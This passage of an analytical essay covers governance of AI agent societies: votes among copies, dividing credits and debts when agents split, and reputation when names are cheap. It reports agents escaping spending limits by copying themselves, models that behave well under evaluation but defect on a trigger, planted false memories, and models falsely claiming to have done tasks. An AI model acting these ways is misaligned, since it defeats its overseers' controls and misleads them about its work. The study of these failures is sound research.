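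Participants in a 2013 online discussion of democracy among uploaded minds, meaning human minds copied into software, proposed several more rules. One kept total voting power constant by dividing it at each copying, so that the balance would shift only when somebody changed their mind. Another gave a new copy its vote after a waiting period, by which time it might have developed views of its own. One participant objected that any required amount of difference would be easy to fake. Another participant added that if the government decided how copies had to differ from their originals, it might as well decide the policy itself. A third proposal replaced elections with a representative assembled from everybody's memories. Duplicate memories would merge, so a thousand copies would contribute no more than one original.

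Another participant doubted that copying was a special problem for democracy. On this view, an election is a peaceful way of finding out which side would win a fight, and a side that can make a million copies really is stronger. The argument has some force in the archive, because eight agents that dislike a rule can obstruct it more effectively than four. But it only works if the copies would still be there to obstruct, and an agent that starts a helper for the ballot and stops it afterwards gains a vote without gaining lasting strength.

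Sharing a vote can also be unfair to copies that have diverged. Schwitzgebel (2023), in *The Full Rights Dilemma for A.I. Systems of Debatable Personhood*, calls an AI that can divide and merge at will a "fission-fusion monster". If each part gets a vote, the AI can divide before an election to gain votes, but if all the parts share one vote, copies that want independent lives have too little say. The twins of Arbel and colleagues raise the same difficulty, since they count as one agent or two depending on whether their interests diverge.

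If all ten archive agents started from one model and the same editor launched them, a strict rule of one vote per lineage gives them a single vote between them, which can't settle their disagreement about the budget. They may not need a vote, because the money and the archive belong to the publisher, and the interest at stake may be the publisher's alone. Asking the editor what to do would be a better procedure than an election, although readers of the log wouldn't consider it a political invention.

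### Ballots that carry notes, consent or a decision

Defenders of voting can reply that copies have reasons to vote that don't depend on independent judgment or rival interests.

Copies with different notes vote on different evidence, but a yes-or-no ballot conveys little of it. Suppose five helpers have each inspected a different hundred photographs and vote on whether the archive has a licensing problem. A helper that found one unlicensed photograph and a helper that found forty may both vote yes. Aksu proves that no series of checks on the same evidence can beat the best decision that the evidence allows. A tester can apply this by giving all the notes to one fresh copy and asking it to decide. If it does as well as the vote, the group's advantage came from the notes and the ballots added nothing. Voting may still help when the notes are too long for one context window.

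Voting can also record consent, and it gives each agent a chance to object before a rule binds it. But consent is easy to manufacture among copies. Bostrom and Shulman warn that informed consent is not a reliable safeguard when an unusually compliant individual can copy itself. Unanimous support for a rule is unreliable for the same reason when an operator has started ten copies of an agreeable agent. After a reset, no agent remembers having agreed, but a line in a shared file recording that the group adopted the rule by eight votes to two still lets a later instance distinguish a binding rule from a passing suggestion.

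Lastly, a vote ends an argument, even among copies. Ten agents that keep overwriting one another's changes to a file need a decision more than they need the best one. A coin toss or a rota would also give them a decision, with less effort, so it is hard to infer much from their choice of a vote.

A log often shows whether the agents think they are making a decision or gathering evidence when they vote. If they record that the group "adopted" a filing convention by eight votes to two, the vote itself decides the convention, so correlation between votes is not a problem. If they write that eight of ten agents "confirmed" a licence, they are treating the tally as evidence. That is a mistake when the agents are copies that read the same caption, because Condorcet's theorem assumes that votes are independent.

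### Rules that would suit copies, and their traces in a log

One vote per model is the simplest alternative to one vote per agent. *Hidden Clones* (Bugaud, 2026) tested a version of it on 17 models from eight families that answer questions about pictures. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.67 within a family and 0.53 between families, and on the main set of questions the 17 models were worth about 2.9 independent voters. Five of them belonged to one family and could outvote better answers from other families. Bugaud let each family settle on one answer and then held a vote between the families. This recovered about a quarter of the questions on which the majority had overruled the best model. But because weak families now had as much say as strong ones, it also lost 1.5 points on the much larger group of easy questions, which roughly cancelled the gain.

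The rule that worked on all three of Bugaud's sets of questions was gentler. It reduced each ballot's weight according to the size of the model's family and increased it according to the accuracy of the family's best member. The improvement was between 0.17 and 0.31 percentage points, so weighting is unlikely to help a group of near-identical voters much.

Model family is also an imperfect guide to which agents make the same mistakes. After allowing for the models' ability and the type of task, Li and Hai found no clear link between the two on bad proposals. The agents would do better to weight votes by measured independence. Suppose seven archive agents run on one model and three on another, the two models are equally accurate, and r is 0.8 within each group. By the formula, the seven ballots are worth 1.21 votes and the three are worth 1.15. A seven-to-three split between the models is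 therefore nearly a tie, and the agents should look for new evidence before acting on it.

Agents can also choose to add voters that run on other models. In Bertalanič and Fortuna's experiments, mixing three model families was the only change that raised the upper limit on a debating team's variety; changing how the copies communicated did not. The added models need to be competent, as Bugaud's results with weak model families show. Agents that can't reach another model can at least write down their answers before they discuss them.

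| Rule | Trace in the log | Easily mistaken for it |
|---|---|---|
| One vote per model or lineage | The voter list gives each agent's model or parent, and the total stays the same when an agent copies itself | A ban on duplicate accounts, which human online polls also have |
| Votes weighted by independence | Agents compare past answers and give less weight to those that fail on the same questions | Extra weight for seniority or good reputation |
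| Deliberate diversity | An agent asks which model a colleague runs on, then seeks a second opinion from another model | A panel of invented experts, all on one model |
| Answers before discussion | Each ballot has an earlier time stamp than the first message that its author read | A secret ballot after a long debate |
| Checking in place of voting | Agents consult a contract, a database or a test before they count heads | A second copy that rereads the same text and approves it |

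The time stamps and model records matter more than the wording of the rule. Agents may draw on the literature on ensembles of models to write about the danger of correlated errors, and then hold an ordinary show of hands. A more convincing sign is a vote whose outcome changes because of the rule, such as a seven-to-three result that the agents decline to act on because the seven share a model.

To judge whether the agents chose well, the tester needs an estimate of r for that group. The tester can get one by slipping questions with known answers into the agents' ordinary work, recording which agents got each one right, and calculating the correlation for every pair across all the questions. Using 1,000 items, Kohli estimated with 95% confidence that the nine judges were worth between 2.07 and 2.31 votes. A run with only a few dozen items will give a much wider range. The agents should answer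 separately, with the notes they would normally have. If r is low because their notes differ, one vote per agent may fit the group after all.

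## Inheritance: what there is to pass on when an agent ends or is copied

Copying an agent creates a second claimant as well as a second voter. Suppose agent 4 at the archive has earned credits that buy computing time, owes some of them to agent 7 and holds the only password to the licensing database. If the publisher copies agent 4, the original and the copy will both remember earning the credits, borrowing from agent 7 and receiving the password. Most inheritance law would not settle their claims, because it applies only after somebody has died.

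### What inheritance does and what it assumes

When the owner of a small print shop dies, inheritance determines who gets the machines and who takes over as manager. The paper supplier still wants payment, so the heirs usually receive only what remains after the debts. Knowledge, such as which customers pay late, passes on less formally, perhaps through a notebook or a daughter who has worked in the shop for years.

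These arrangements assume that the owner has died and that the heirs are other people, who never dealt with the supplier and may not know about the debt. Property such as a printing press also can't be in two workshops at once, so the others can't have what one heir takes.

How far human inheritance carries over to agents depends on what the agents hold. Skills stored in the weights don't need to be passed on, because every copy already has them. Notes can be shared with every agent without anyone losing them, so a group that leaves a memory file to one chosen heir is probably following a human template. Credits stay scarce as long as the ledger lists each one only once. Some permissions can be shared, such as answering readers' letters, but a publisher may want only one agent to be able to delete files. For debts and promises, the creditor must be able to find whoever owes them.

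### What an agent loses when it ends

| Ending | What usually remains | What may be lost |
|---|---|---|
| The session ends | Weights, memory file, account, access rights, credits | The conversation, unfinished work that the agent did not write down, promises |
| Somebody wipes the memory file | Weights, account, credits, debts, other agents' records | Notes, and the agent's knowledge of its own debts and tasks |
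| The operator deletes the agent | Weights, and any files that the operator keeps | Account, access rights, and a holder for the credits and debts |
| The provider retires the model | Notes, account, tasks | The model's particular skills and habits |

The end of a session is the most common kind of ending and does the least damage. Promises are the most likely thing to be lost, and some could never have been kept. Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Commitments*, give the example of a chatbot that offers to remind somebody tomorrow although it runs only when the user writes. They gave several models 293 requests of this kind. Four small, openly available models, which had no tools and no information about when they would run, promised something they could not do or claimed to have already done it in 45.9% of their replies. GPT-6.1 Sol, a much stronger model, did so in 4.4%, mostly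 because it declined or asked a question instead. Even with a suitable tool, such as a scheduler, all the models sometimes promised a reminder without setting one.

The requests came from people, and agents may deal with one another differently. Still, a tester should expect logs in which an agent offers to check something tomorrow and no instance is scheduled to do so. Tang and colleagues define a commitment by six items: who owes it, to whom, what action, under what condition, by when, and what would release the debtor. If the archive agents wrote down those six items for every promise, any later instance could keep the promise. Such a job list would suit them better than a will.

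If agent 4 loses its memory file, the agent keeps its account, its credits and its debt to agent 7, but it no longer knows about the debt. Nothing has to pass to another agent, because agent 4 still exists. A shared ledger that agent 4 reads at the start of each session would solve the problem.

Deletion is the closest an agent comes to death, but what it removes depends on the software. *L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Amazon in which an agent consists of a name and a set of stored records. When the operator retires an agent, the system deletes its permissions and budget, so nothing can run under that name again. The agent's mail and its own edited copy of its instructions remain until a later clean-up step. Its finished work and the complete log of its sessions survive both steps. Retiring an agent also retires every agent it started, so its offspring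 lose their rights and stop, unlike human heirs, who gain something when a parent dies.

When a model is retired, every agent that runs on it is affected, but their notes and accounts can survive. Zhao and Zhao moved a personal agent from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, which also meant changing the software around the model. The agent's identity record, its memory and the numbers of 22 past tasks came through intact, but they did not test whether it still behaved like the same agent. Model retirement resembles human inheritance more than the other endings do, because the notes pass to a reader with different skills and habits, who may need explanations that the writer thought unnecessary.

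### Splitting an agent with 100 credits and a debt of 30

Suppose agent 4 has 100 credits, owes 30 to agent 7 and splits into two copies, 4a and 4b. The group can divide agent 4's credits and debt in several ways.

| Rule | 4a | 4b | Credits in existence | What agent 7 can collect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full duplication | 100 credits, owes 30 | 100 credits, owes 30 | 200 | 30 from each, if both honour the debt |
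| Equal shares | 50 credits, owes 15 | 50 credits, owes 15 | 100 | 15 from each |
| Sole heir | 100 credits, owes 30 | Nothing | 100 | 30 from 4a |
| Joint debt | 50 credits | 50 credits | 100 | 30 in total, from either or both |

Duplicating an agent along with its credits creates money. If all ten archive agents start with 100 credits and one of them duplicates itself, the supply rises from 1,000 to 1,100. If they all do so, there are 2,000 credits to spend on the same computing time, and agent 7's loan is repaid in credits that buy about half as much. An agent that doubled ten times would become 1,024 agents with 102,400 credits between them.

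A software oversight can let an agent multiply its permissions by copying itself. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations*, describe an agent that may spend 100 units and produces two successors. A system that checks each successor separately approves both, because neither exceeds its parent's limit, and together they can spend 200. Dividing permissions between copies can also go wrong. If one copy keeps the right to read confidential data and the other keeps the right to send messages outside, the two can cooperate to do something nobody authorised.

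The other three rules keep the supply at 100 but expose agent 7 to different risks. Suppose each copy independently has a 10% chance of going broke before the loan is due. Agent 7 then has an 81% chance of getting the full 30 under equal shares, 90% under a sole heir and 99% under joint debt, where either copy can cover the loan alone because each has 50 credits. If 4a pays everything, it has 20 credits left while 4b still has 50, so the group also needs a rule that lets 4a reclaim 15 from 4b.

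The advantage of joint debt shrinks if the copies tend to fail together, as agents with the same weights may well do. If 4a and 4b always make the same bad purchase on the same day, agent 7's chance of full repayment is 90% under all three rules. A second debtor with the same habits adds little security, just as a second ballot from the same model adds little information to a vote. A creditor who understood this might ask for a guarantor that runs on a different model.

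A splitting rule has to prevent a fifth arrangement, in which agent 4 gives all 100 credits to 4a and the whole debt to 4b. The supply stays at 100 and every debt has a debtor, but agent 7 gets nothing.

In *If Uploads Come First*, the economist Robin Hanson (1994) considers a sole heir among human minds copied into software. He imagines a contract lawyer who keeps her painting, spouse and job while her copy starts from scratch. She might agree if she expected the copy to earn enough for a life worth living, even if it had to begin with a loan to pay for its hardware. Agent 4b would be in much the same position, because without credits it can't buy the computing time to earn any. If 4a lends it 20, the total supply of credits is unchanged. In L3M, a parent likewise lends to the agents it starts, so everything its descendants can spend comes out of its own budget. Eisenach and colleagues proved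 that this limit holds for a single round of loans, and say that later loans and repayments need further proof.

### Three ways to treat a copy

All these rules assume that 4b is a new member of the group. Gurney and Morstatter argue that this is one choice among several, and that people overlook the others because every institution they know was made by humans, who learn skills slowly, can't open their minds for inspection and each persist as one person. Human history includes many institutions but only one kind of participant, so it is limited evidence of how participants' capacities shape the institutions they can have. When a skill can be copied with almost no effort, computing time, access and the checking of work become the scarce resources, and arrangements designed for scarce skill may no longer make sense.

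Gurney and Morstatter treat institutions as places on a map instead of items on a list. The nine features on their provisional map include positions, duties, information, lasting facts, how an institution allocates things, the order in which events must happen and how it deals with outside bodies. "Auction" is the name of a region on this map, and neighbouring forms may differ in a single feature. Barter, for example, becomes gift-giving when nobody has to give anything back. A search for new institutions could start in the regions that have no name. Since Gurney and Morstatter drew the map from human institutions, they expect that agents will eventually reveal features it lacks.

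They illustrated the idea by simulating copied route planners. Eight customers posted prepaid tasks, which competed for four computing slots. When a copy counted as a new supplier, the simulation ended with 40 participants: 16 originals, 16 copies and 8 customers.

Where copying created only licensed capacity, there were 24 participants. Each of the 64 tasks went to a temporary worker that had no account and disappeared when it finished, and the original owner collected the payment. Under this rule, there is nothing to divide when agent 4 splits, because it still has one account with 100 credits and one debt of 30 while working in two places.

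When a copy counted as a successor in a lineage, there were again 40 participants. A task given to a lineage created one duty shared by all its members. Whichever member did the work was paid and released the others from that duty.

Under that last rule, successors took on commitments but no money, so applying it to the loan would leave 4a with 100 credits and 4b with none, and both would be liable for the 30. Agent 7 can only gain, since it keeps its original debtor and gets another. The rule is much worse for 4b, which starts with a debt and no money and might stop cooperating.

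The simulation can't show whether it would, since no task failed and the providers started with empty accounts, so inheriting no money made no difference. Gurney and Morstatter write that the simulation provides no evidence about efficiency, incentives or realism. The simulation does show that software can run all three arrangements without contradiction, since an automatic check confirmed that each run followed its declared rules.

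The lineage is the most interesting of the three for a tester looking for invention. Gurney and Morstatter searched for a complete precedent in service contracts, licensing, agency, company succession and division, and group commitments. They found forms that resemble its parts but none that matches the whole. They call it only a candidate for a new form, because whether a form is new depends on the list of precedents it is compared with. A tester faces the same problem and should write that list before the run, so that the results can't influence which precedents are left out.

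### Who may authorise a successor

People usually name their own heirs, and a court or notary can check the will. When two copies of an agent have identical memories, those memories give neither copy the better claim, so *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (Zhao and Zhao) separates the authority to continue an agent from its memory. A human custodian decides when a successor takes over. The agent can save its own state and help test the new installation, but it can't appoint its successor unless the custodian has deliberately given it that power.

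In a handover, the old instance stops taking on work, and the software raises a counter so that it can reject any action that carries an earlier number. The software then saves the agent's identity, memory and pending tasks, checks them, loads them in the new place and checks them again. The new instance resumes the work only after the second check. The old one must stay inactive even if it reconnects, and a custodian who wants to go back to it must first confirm that the new one isn't running.

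Zhao and Zhao tested the procedure with five round trips between two systems, Codex and Muse. All five succeeded on the first attempt, and the old installations would not run after they had handed over. In another test, they killed a worker halfway through. Its replacement continued from the saved state, and the software rejected a late reply addressed to the dead worker. The tasks were small sums, and a person supervised every run. Services such as Slack do not check the counter, so someone who privately copied agent 4, along with working passwords, could let the copy go on acting as agent 4.

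Zhu and Wang add rules for the authority that a successor receives. The system withdraws the old version's rights and activates the new one's in a single step, so the two versions can never spend at the same time. When an agent splits, its successors divide its remaining budget. A candidate can't vouch for itself through reviewers it controls. Revoking an ancestor's authority also revokes its descendants' authority, unless an independent authority gives them a new grant. Zhu and Wang proved that these rules hold as long as every protected action passes through the checking service.

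Legal proposals would also require approval from outside the agent. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes that a copy must have its own entry in a registry before it can act. Banks and airlines would refuse to deal with an unregistered copy, and the person responsible for the original could be liable for what the copy did. People would write the conditions for approval in advance, because agents copy themselves too fast for anyone to judge each case.

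*Code Is the Body* (2026), an earlier work on the same software lineage as Zhao and Zhao's agent, has a separate rule for descendants meant to live independently. A descendant inherits code and tools but gets its own identity, mission and history, and it starts with an empty private memory. The prototype's line runs from Lucy to Adam to Seth to Enoch, and the last three names come from Genesis. A family tree like this in a log is poor evidence that anyone has thought about copying, because people readily use family trees for software versions, and models trained on their writing will too.

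All these schemes rely on someone outside the agents. If a society has no custodian, its members have to decide which copy continues, and then 4a and 4b may both vote on their own case.

### Companies divide and offices change hands

Succession without death is an old idea. A mayor who loses an election hands over the office, and companies split, merge and sell their branches. If an agent society worked out how to divide agent 4, the agents might only be recalling business practices from their training data.

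Company law covers the splitting example fairly well. Under the Delaware Code's *Division of a limited liability company* (2024), a company can divide into two or more without winding up its business. A written plan allocates its assets and debts, and the resulting companies are jointly liable for any debt the plan leaves out. They are also jointly liable for a debt if a court finds that its allocation was a fraudulent transfer, as it might if one company got the money and another got the debt. For six years, a named contact must tell any creditor who asks, free of charge and within 30 days, which company now owes the money. In European Union company law, *Protection of the interests of creditors of companies involved in a division* makes the other companies liable if the one that took on a debt fails to pay. National law may limit each company's liability to the net assets it received.

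The Soviet Union's successor states tried several of the splitting rules in turn, according to Storchak's *Russia's Role in Evolution of Paris Club*, an account from inside the Russian finance ministry. The Soviet Union owed foreign creditors about $97 billion when it collapsed. In October 1991, twelve republics promised to take joint responsibility for the debt. The creditors then accepted a division into shares, including 62.32% for Russia and 16.37% for Ukraine. But most republics could not pay, and in 1992 Russia paid only a tenth of the amount due that year. Russia then took over the whole debt in exchange for the Soviet Union's financial assets, an arrangement known as the zero option.

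The arrangement calmed the creditors, who had feared a default, but Russia, the sole heir, did less well from it. The assets were nominally worth about $150 billion, but in 1992 Russia collected only $120 million of the roughly $10 billion due. The Moscow Times' *Russia, Ukraine Reach Zero Option Deal* quoted the Ukrainian prime minister as saying that his country now owed nothing, "but nobody owes Ukraine anything either." By Storchak's account, Ukraine then refused to ratify the deal. Agents that choose a sole heir could have the same trouble collecting if agent 4's wealth consisted of other agents' promises.

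Equal shares, a sole heir and joint debt all have human precedents, and some may fit agents well. Division with a written plan suits a split whose total must stay constant. Joint liability protects a creditor who had no say in the split, at least where the copies don't fail together. Offices may be the best fit for agents that forget, because a promise by the "keeper of licences" can bind whichever instance holds that role tomorrow, just as a letter to the mayor reaches whoever is mayor. Wills make most sense where an agent does end, as in OpenLife, where an empty budget counted as death. Even there, the will need not cover the notes, since every survivor can have a copy.

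The objection is weaker against rewinding, because an agent, unlike a company, can be returned to an earlier state. Suppose agent 4 spends its 100 credits in the afternoon and the publisher then restores its memory from that morning. The agent believes it still has 100 credits, although the shop has already delivered the goods. Zhu and Wang treat the restored agent as a new generation, which gets back none of the authority that its predecessor spent. Human law has rules for people who forget a purchase, but none for a buyer whom somebody else has reset and who may ask for the same reset again.

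A reply to a creditor within 30 days is useful when companies divide once every few years. But an agent could split, spend its money and delete the copies in an afternoon, so its creditor needs that reply at the moment of the split.

### Signs of an invented form in a log

The words agents use are weak evidence about whether their inheritance rules fit them. "Heir", "legacy" and "estate" come from human inheritance, but agents could use them for a sensible rule about ledgers. Notes to a later self, which agents on open platforms already write, are also familiar from fiction, so they are weak evidence too. Tracking what happens to each kind of possession is more informative. A group that follows the human template would pass on agent 4's notes, credits, password and debts as one bundle to one successor. A group that has noticed that its members can be copied might copy the notes to everyone,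 divide the credits, give the password to one copy and hold both copies liable for the debts. To do that, the group has to consider whether each item can be in two places at once.

If the rule works, the ledger's total should be unchanged after a split, and the entry should name the parent, both shares and whoever owes agent 7. A society that gives each newcomer 50 credits also rewards splitting, even if the copies divide their parent's money honestly. If its agents start paying that allowance only once per lineage, they have probably noticed that copies differ from ordinary newcomers. This problem could arise wherever agents can admit members, as some tried to do in Emergence World.

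A rule about rewinding would be stronger evidence of invention than a rule about splitting, because it has no close model in company law. It could be as short as "a restored agent owes the debts recorded in the ledger, whatever it remembers". Models may still have learned the idea from writing about databases, where restoring a backup causes the same problem. The tester should also check when the rule appeared. If the agents adopted it after a restored agent spent its money twice, they were responding to an event they had seen.

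Inheritance rules count as the agents' invention only if the platform didn't already determine the outcome. Agents in L3M can't invent a rule that keeps budgets constant across copies, since the software already enforces one. If the operator duplicates agents' accounts along with their files, the agents can't easily prevent inflation. A will that passes a memory file from agent 4 to agent 7 means little if agent 7 could already read the file. Before interpreting the agents' rules, the tester should split an agent in a trial run and record what the software does with its credits, debts and passwords when given no instructions.

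## Reputation: who carries a record when names are cheap and memory is wiped

When agent 4 at the archive splits into 4a and 4b, its colleagues have to decide how far to trust each copy. Agent 4 has checked licences carefully for months, and agent 7 now accepts its word without rereading the contracts. Agent 7 could extend that trust to both copies, one or neither, depending on whether agent 4 earned its reputation through its weights, its notes, its instructions or the publisher behind it. People rarely face this question because a person's name, memory and skills stay together in one body.

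### How a record changes conduct

Suppose agent 7 promises to repair a hundred broken links by Friday and repairs thirty. Agent 4 records this under agent 7's name in a ledger everyone can read. The following week, agents with urgent repairs take them to agent 9 instead. Agent 7 earns fewer credits, starts to keep its promises and gradually wins the work back. Reputation is this loop, in which others see an agent's conduct, record it under a name and treat the agent accordingly, and the agent adjusts.

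The ledger would be useful even if agent 7 never changed, because the other agents could use it to avoid agent 7. In an example from Hu and colleagues, a low Uber rating puts customers off a driver, and the company may remove drivers whose ratings fall below a certain threshold. Even if AI agents can't feel such a punishment, a low rating would still warn customers.

### Eight conditions and four features that break them

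Four features of language model agents undermine the eight conditions that Hu and colleagues set for reputation. They call them modular assemblage (an agent's parts can be swapped), persona fluidity (its character can change), detachable memory (its memory can be removed) and trivial fungibility (nothing protects it from being copied).

| Condition | What it requires | Features that undermine it |
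|---|---|---|
| Persistent identity | The same party stays behind the name | Swappable parts, copying |
| Behavioural continuity | Past conduct predicts future conduct | Changeable character, swappable parts |
| Iteration | The same party comes back for more dealings | Changeable character, swappable parts |
| Memory | Both the bearer and the community keep records | Removable memory, copying |
| Observability | Others see the conduct or get reliable reports of it | Changeable character, swappable parts |
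| Sanction sensitivity | A bad record costs the bearer enough to change its conduct | Removable memory, copying |
| Costly identity | A new name is expensive | Swappable parts, copying |
| Social learning | Others learn from what happens to offenders | Removable memory, copying |

An operator can replace an agent's model, instructions, tools or memory without changing its name. Hu and colleagues call the name the container and the combination of parts the configuration. An agent's behavior comes from its configuration, but most agent identity schemes check only the container, so a rating may describe a configuration the agent no longer has.

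An agent's character can also change while its components stay the same. In research that Hu and colleagues cite, giving a model a different persona made its output up to six times as toxic. Other models behaved well under evaluation but stopped when a trigger appeared, so a clean record can mislead even if every entry is true.

Memory files can be attacked as well as wiped. Using one technique, attackers planted false memories in agents 98.2% of the time by sending only ordinary queries.

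Operators can exploit these weaknesses to give an agent a reputation it hasn't earned. They can run a cheaper model under a trusted name, drop a name with a bad record and start again under a new one, or copy a trusted agent, alter the copy and use its resemblance to the original to win trust. Agents also work fast enough to build a good record in a few hours of tiny jobs and then use it to commit one large fraud.

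Punishing the operator works when an identifiable company is behind the agent. It gets harder once agents hire other agents, because the person at the start of the chain may take the blame for choices they never saw. It fails when nobody is responsible, as with an abandoned agent that still runs. Hu and colleagues also conclude that none of the usual purposes of punishment (deterrence, retribution, removing the offender and reform) works on an agent.

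They would replace ratings after the fact with rules and monitoring in advance. A cryptographic link would tie an agent's identity to its configuration, so that any change to its model, instructions, tools or memory triggered a new evaluation. Software would compare the agent's actions with its declared purpose as it worked, and restrict or stop it if they did not match. At the archive, agent 7 could not delete a photograph without passing a check, however good its record.

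This argument is strong when a single failure does serious damage, because a bad rating comes too late to save the photograph. It is weaker for ordinary work. A monitor can catch agent 7 breaking a rule, but if agent 7 follows the rules and does slow, slightly careless repairs, colleagues who compare results are more likely than the monitor to notice.

The proposal also leaves reputation a larger role than its conclusion suggests. It resets an agent's reputation when the agent's configuration changes, which implies that the agent has a reputation while its configuration stays the same. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that they have not settled how finely to define a configuration. If every new line in a memory file counted as a change, an agent that took notes each evening would lose its record every day.

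### How many partners have to know

Reputation can support cooperation even when some people never hear about a bad deed. Nowak and Sigmund (1998), in *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring / The Dynamics of Indirect Reciprocity*, calculated how many people can be unaware of it. In their model, members of a population meet in random pairs, and one of the two can help the other at a cost c, giving the other a larger benefit b. Helping raises the helper's public score by one, and refusing lowers it by one. The two may never meet again, so the helper's reward comes from third parties who see the score, which is called indirect reciprocity.

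Let q be the chance that a partner knows an agent's score, and suppose that partners who don't know it help anyway. An agent that refuses to help saves c. The next time it needs help itself, it loses b if its partner knows about the refusal, which costs it qb on average. In this simplified version of the argument, helping pays when qb is greater than c, or

q > c / b

If help costs the giver 1 credit and is worth 4 to the receiver, cooperation holds only if q, the probability that a partner knows an agent's record, exceeds 0.25. If the archive agents consult the ledger before 40% of their dealings, a refusal saves 1 credit and costs an average of 0.4 × 4 = 1.6, so helping is the better policy. But if half of the agents that refuse come back under new names, their bad records reach a partner only 20% of the time. A refusal then costs an average of 0.8 credits, less than the 1 credit it saves,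 and cooperation fails. With these numbers, it fails once more than 37.5% of the agents that refuse escape their records.

Agents have an advantage over people here because a platform can load the ledger into every context window before any dealing. This brings q close to 1, higher than gossip could in any village. Cooperation could then survive as long as fewer than three in four defectors escaped. The advantage disappears if the software loads only the top of a long file and the relevant entry is further down.

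Nowak and Sigmund note that their condition resembles Hamilton's rule from biology, under which natural selection favors helping a relative when relatedness exceeds c/b. Exact copies have a relatedness of 1, so by that rule they should help one another whenever the benefit exceeds the cost, with no need for reputations. But Hamilton's rule works because helping relatives spreads the helper's genes, whereas the archive agents' weights don't multiply when one of them does well, unless the publisher decides to start more copies. Hao and Ho's scenarios also suggest that models don't ordinarily identify with their copies. Copies with separate budgets may therefore need a ledger as much as strangers do.

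The scoring rule also matters. *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise*, a later theoretical study, divides a social norm into an assessment rule, which sets how an agent's conduct changes its record, and an action rule, which sets how others treat the agent given that record. Under Nowak and Sigmund's assessment rule, an agent loses a point for refusing to help a known cheat, just as it would for refusing anyone else. Under later norms, the score also depends on whom the agent refused. A tester should look for both rules in the log, because agents may keep careful scores without ever acting on them.

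### New names and forged ones

Friedman and Resnick's *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001) studies communities whose members can change their names freely. Players meet in random pairs. Each gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheater gets 2 and the cooperator loses 1. After every round, a share α of the players leaves for good and newcomers replace them.

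If players cannot change their names, they can keep almost everybody honest by cheating whoever misbehaved in the previous round. An offender who can take a new name escapes this punishment by returning as a newcomer. The community can then make newcomers "pay their dues" by letting veterans cheat them some of the time. This makes starting again unattractive enough to deter cheating, but it also penalizes genuine newcomers.

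The average payoff under this system is 1 − α/(2 − α), where α is the share of players who leave each round and 1 would mean full cooperation. It is about 0.95 if a tenth of the players leave each round and 0.89 if a fifth do. Friedman and Resnick proved that no other stable arrangement does noticeably better in a large population where players occasionally make mistakes. Each player loses about half a unit over its whole stay, so the dues take a larger share of the payoff from those who stay briefly. Distrusting newcomers is often sensible among people, but it would greatly lower the average payoff in a society that starts fresh instances every hour.

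The archive may not need to require dues from newcomers. Newcomers owe dues because nobody can tell them from returning cheats, but the publisher's software records when it started each instance and from which parent. A ledger listing every newcomer's parent would serve the same purpose more efficiently.

Friedman and Resnick considered other remedies for communities without such logs. An entry fee high enough to deter rich cheats would keep out poor members who would have behaved well. Alternatively, a trusted issuer could give each person a single name for that community without learning which name belongs to whom. They compared this to an applicant writing a new name on a sheet, sealing it in an envelope lined with carbon paper, and signing the outside. The issuer checks that this person has not applied before and signs the envelope, and the carbon paper copies the issuer's signature onto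 the sheet. With agents, the issuer would first have to decide whether a copy counts as a new person.

A good reputation can also tempt an agent to cheat. In the economic model in *Tempting the Agent*, higher ratings and a longer record attract more business, so a successful agent has more to lose by cheating but also more to steal. Suppose agent 7 sells link repairs to other publishers, earns 5 credits a day and holds 60 in advance payments. If it keeps the payments and starts again under a new name, it needs ten days to find comparable work. It gains 60 credits and loses 50 in earnings, so cheating is more profitable. If it also had to forfeit a deposit of 20 credits, cheating would cost it 70, and honesty would be more profitable. But deposits tie up money, which makes honest business more expensive too, and in the model this can affect how much effort the agent puts into its work.

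One party may also use many names at once. Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* shows why a network of strangers can't reliably detect this without a central authority. The network could give each member a puzzle that takes all of an ordinary computer's power, but a member with ten times that power could solve ten puzzles and pass as ten members. The puzzles also have to arrive simultaneously, or one machine could solve them in turn for any number of names.

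Vouching does not solve the problem. If a newcomer needs only three members to vouch for it, three dishonest members can admit as many invented newcomers as they like. Douceur finds this flaw in the "Web of Trust", so the OpenLife agents' version of it would be unsafe in an open market. Forged members were little threat in OpenLife itself, because the researchers ran the whole group.

Markets for AI agents already have this problem. ERC-8004 is a proposed standard for listing AI agents and their ratings on Ethereum, a public blockchain. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) studied the standard's use on three blockchains and found that most registered identities were placeholders with no working agent behind them. Rating manipulation through forged identities was widespread on all three. The paper's recommendations include tying each rating to a verifiable transaction and making influence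 cost more when more is at stake. Hu and colleagues point out that ERC-8004 ties an identity to a wallet address, so an operator can replace the agent and keep its ratings.

### Whose memory the loop needs

The claim that reputation needs continuous memory combines two kinds of memory, the bearer's and the community's. *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* distinguishes direct reciprocity, in which two parties return each other's favours and rely on what each remembers, from indirect reciprocity, which relies on a group's collective memory. Hu and colleagues require both kinds of memory. But the ledger outlasts agent 7's context reset, and agent 4 can read it in the morning even if both agents have forgotten what happened.

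In Nowak and Sigmund's simulations, players needed no memory to carry a reputation. Each followed a fixed rule, such as helping anyone whose score was zero or higher. In one run with 100 players, the recipient of help gained ten times what the helper lost, and each player took part in an average of only 2.5 dealings per generation. After 166 generations, every player followed that rule. It spread because players with more successful rules left more offspring, not because any individual learned. An operator who keeps the instructions that earn good ratings and discards the rest would have a similar effect on a group of agents.

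An agent can also respond to a reputation system without remembering its past. If agent 7 knows that missing deadlines will mean less work next week, it has a reason to meet them, whatever it did last week. To respond this way, it needs a goal, some knowledge of the rule and the prospect of further dealings under the same name.

Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, tested whether language models respond to such a prospect. They told the agents to pursue their own long-term interest in a helping game in which no pair met twice. With no way to spread reputations, six of the eight models never helped, and the other two helped 36% and 8% of the time. The researchers then let each agent that had been given or refused help post a message about the other agent in a public log. Cooperation rose to between 60% and 100%, depending on the model. In its reasoning mode, DeepSeek-V3.1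 went from never helping to always helping.

The reasoning models also seemed to understand why a record matters. When the game had a known last round, so that a good reputation eventually became worthless, they mostly refused to help even when there was a public log. They generally helped more when future rewards counted for more. This is evidence against the view that an agent must feel shame or pain before its reputation can influence it, though the models' self-interest came from their instructions.

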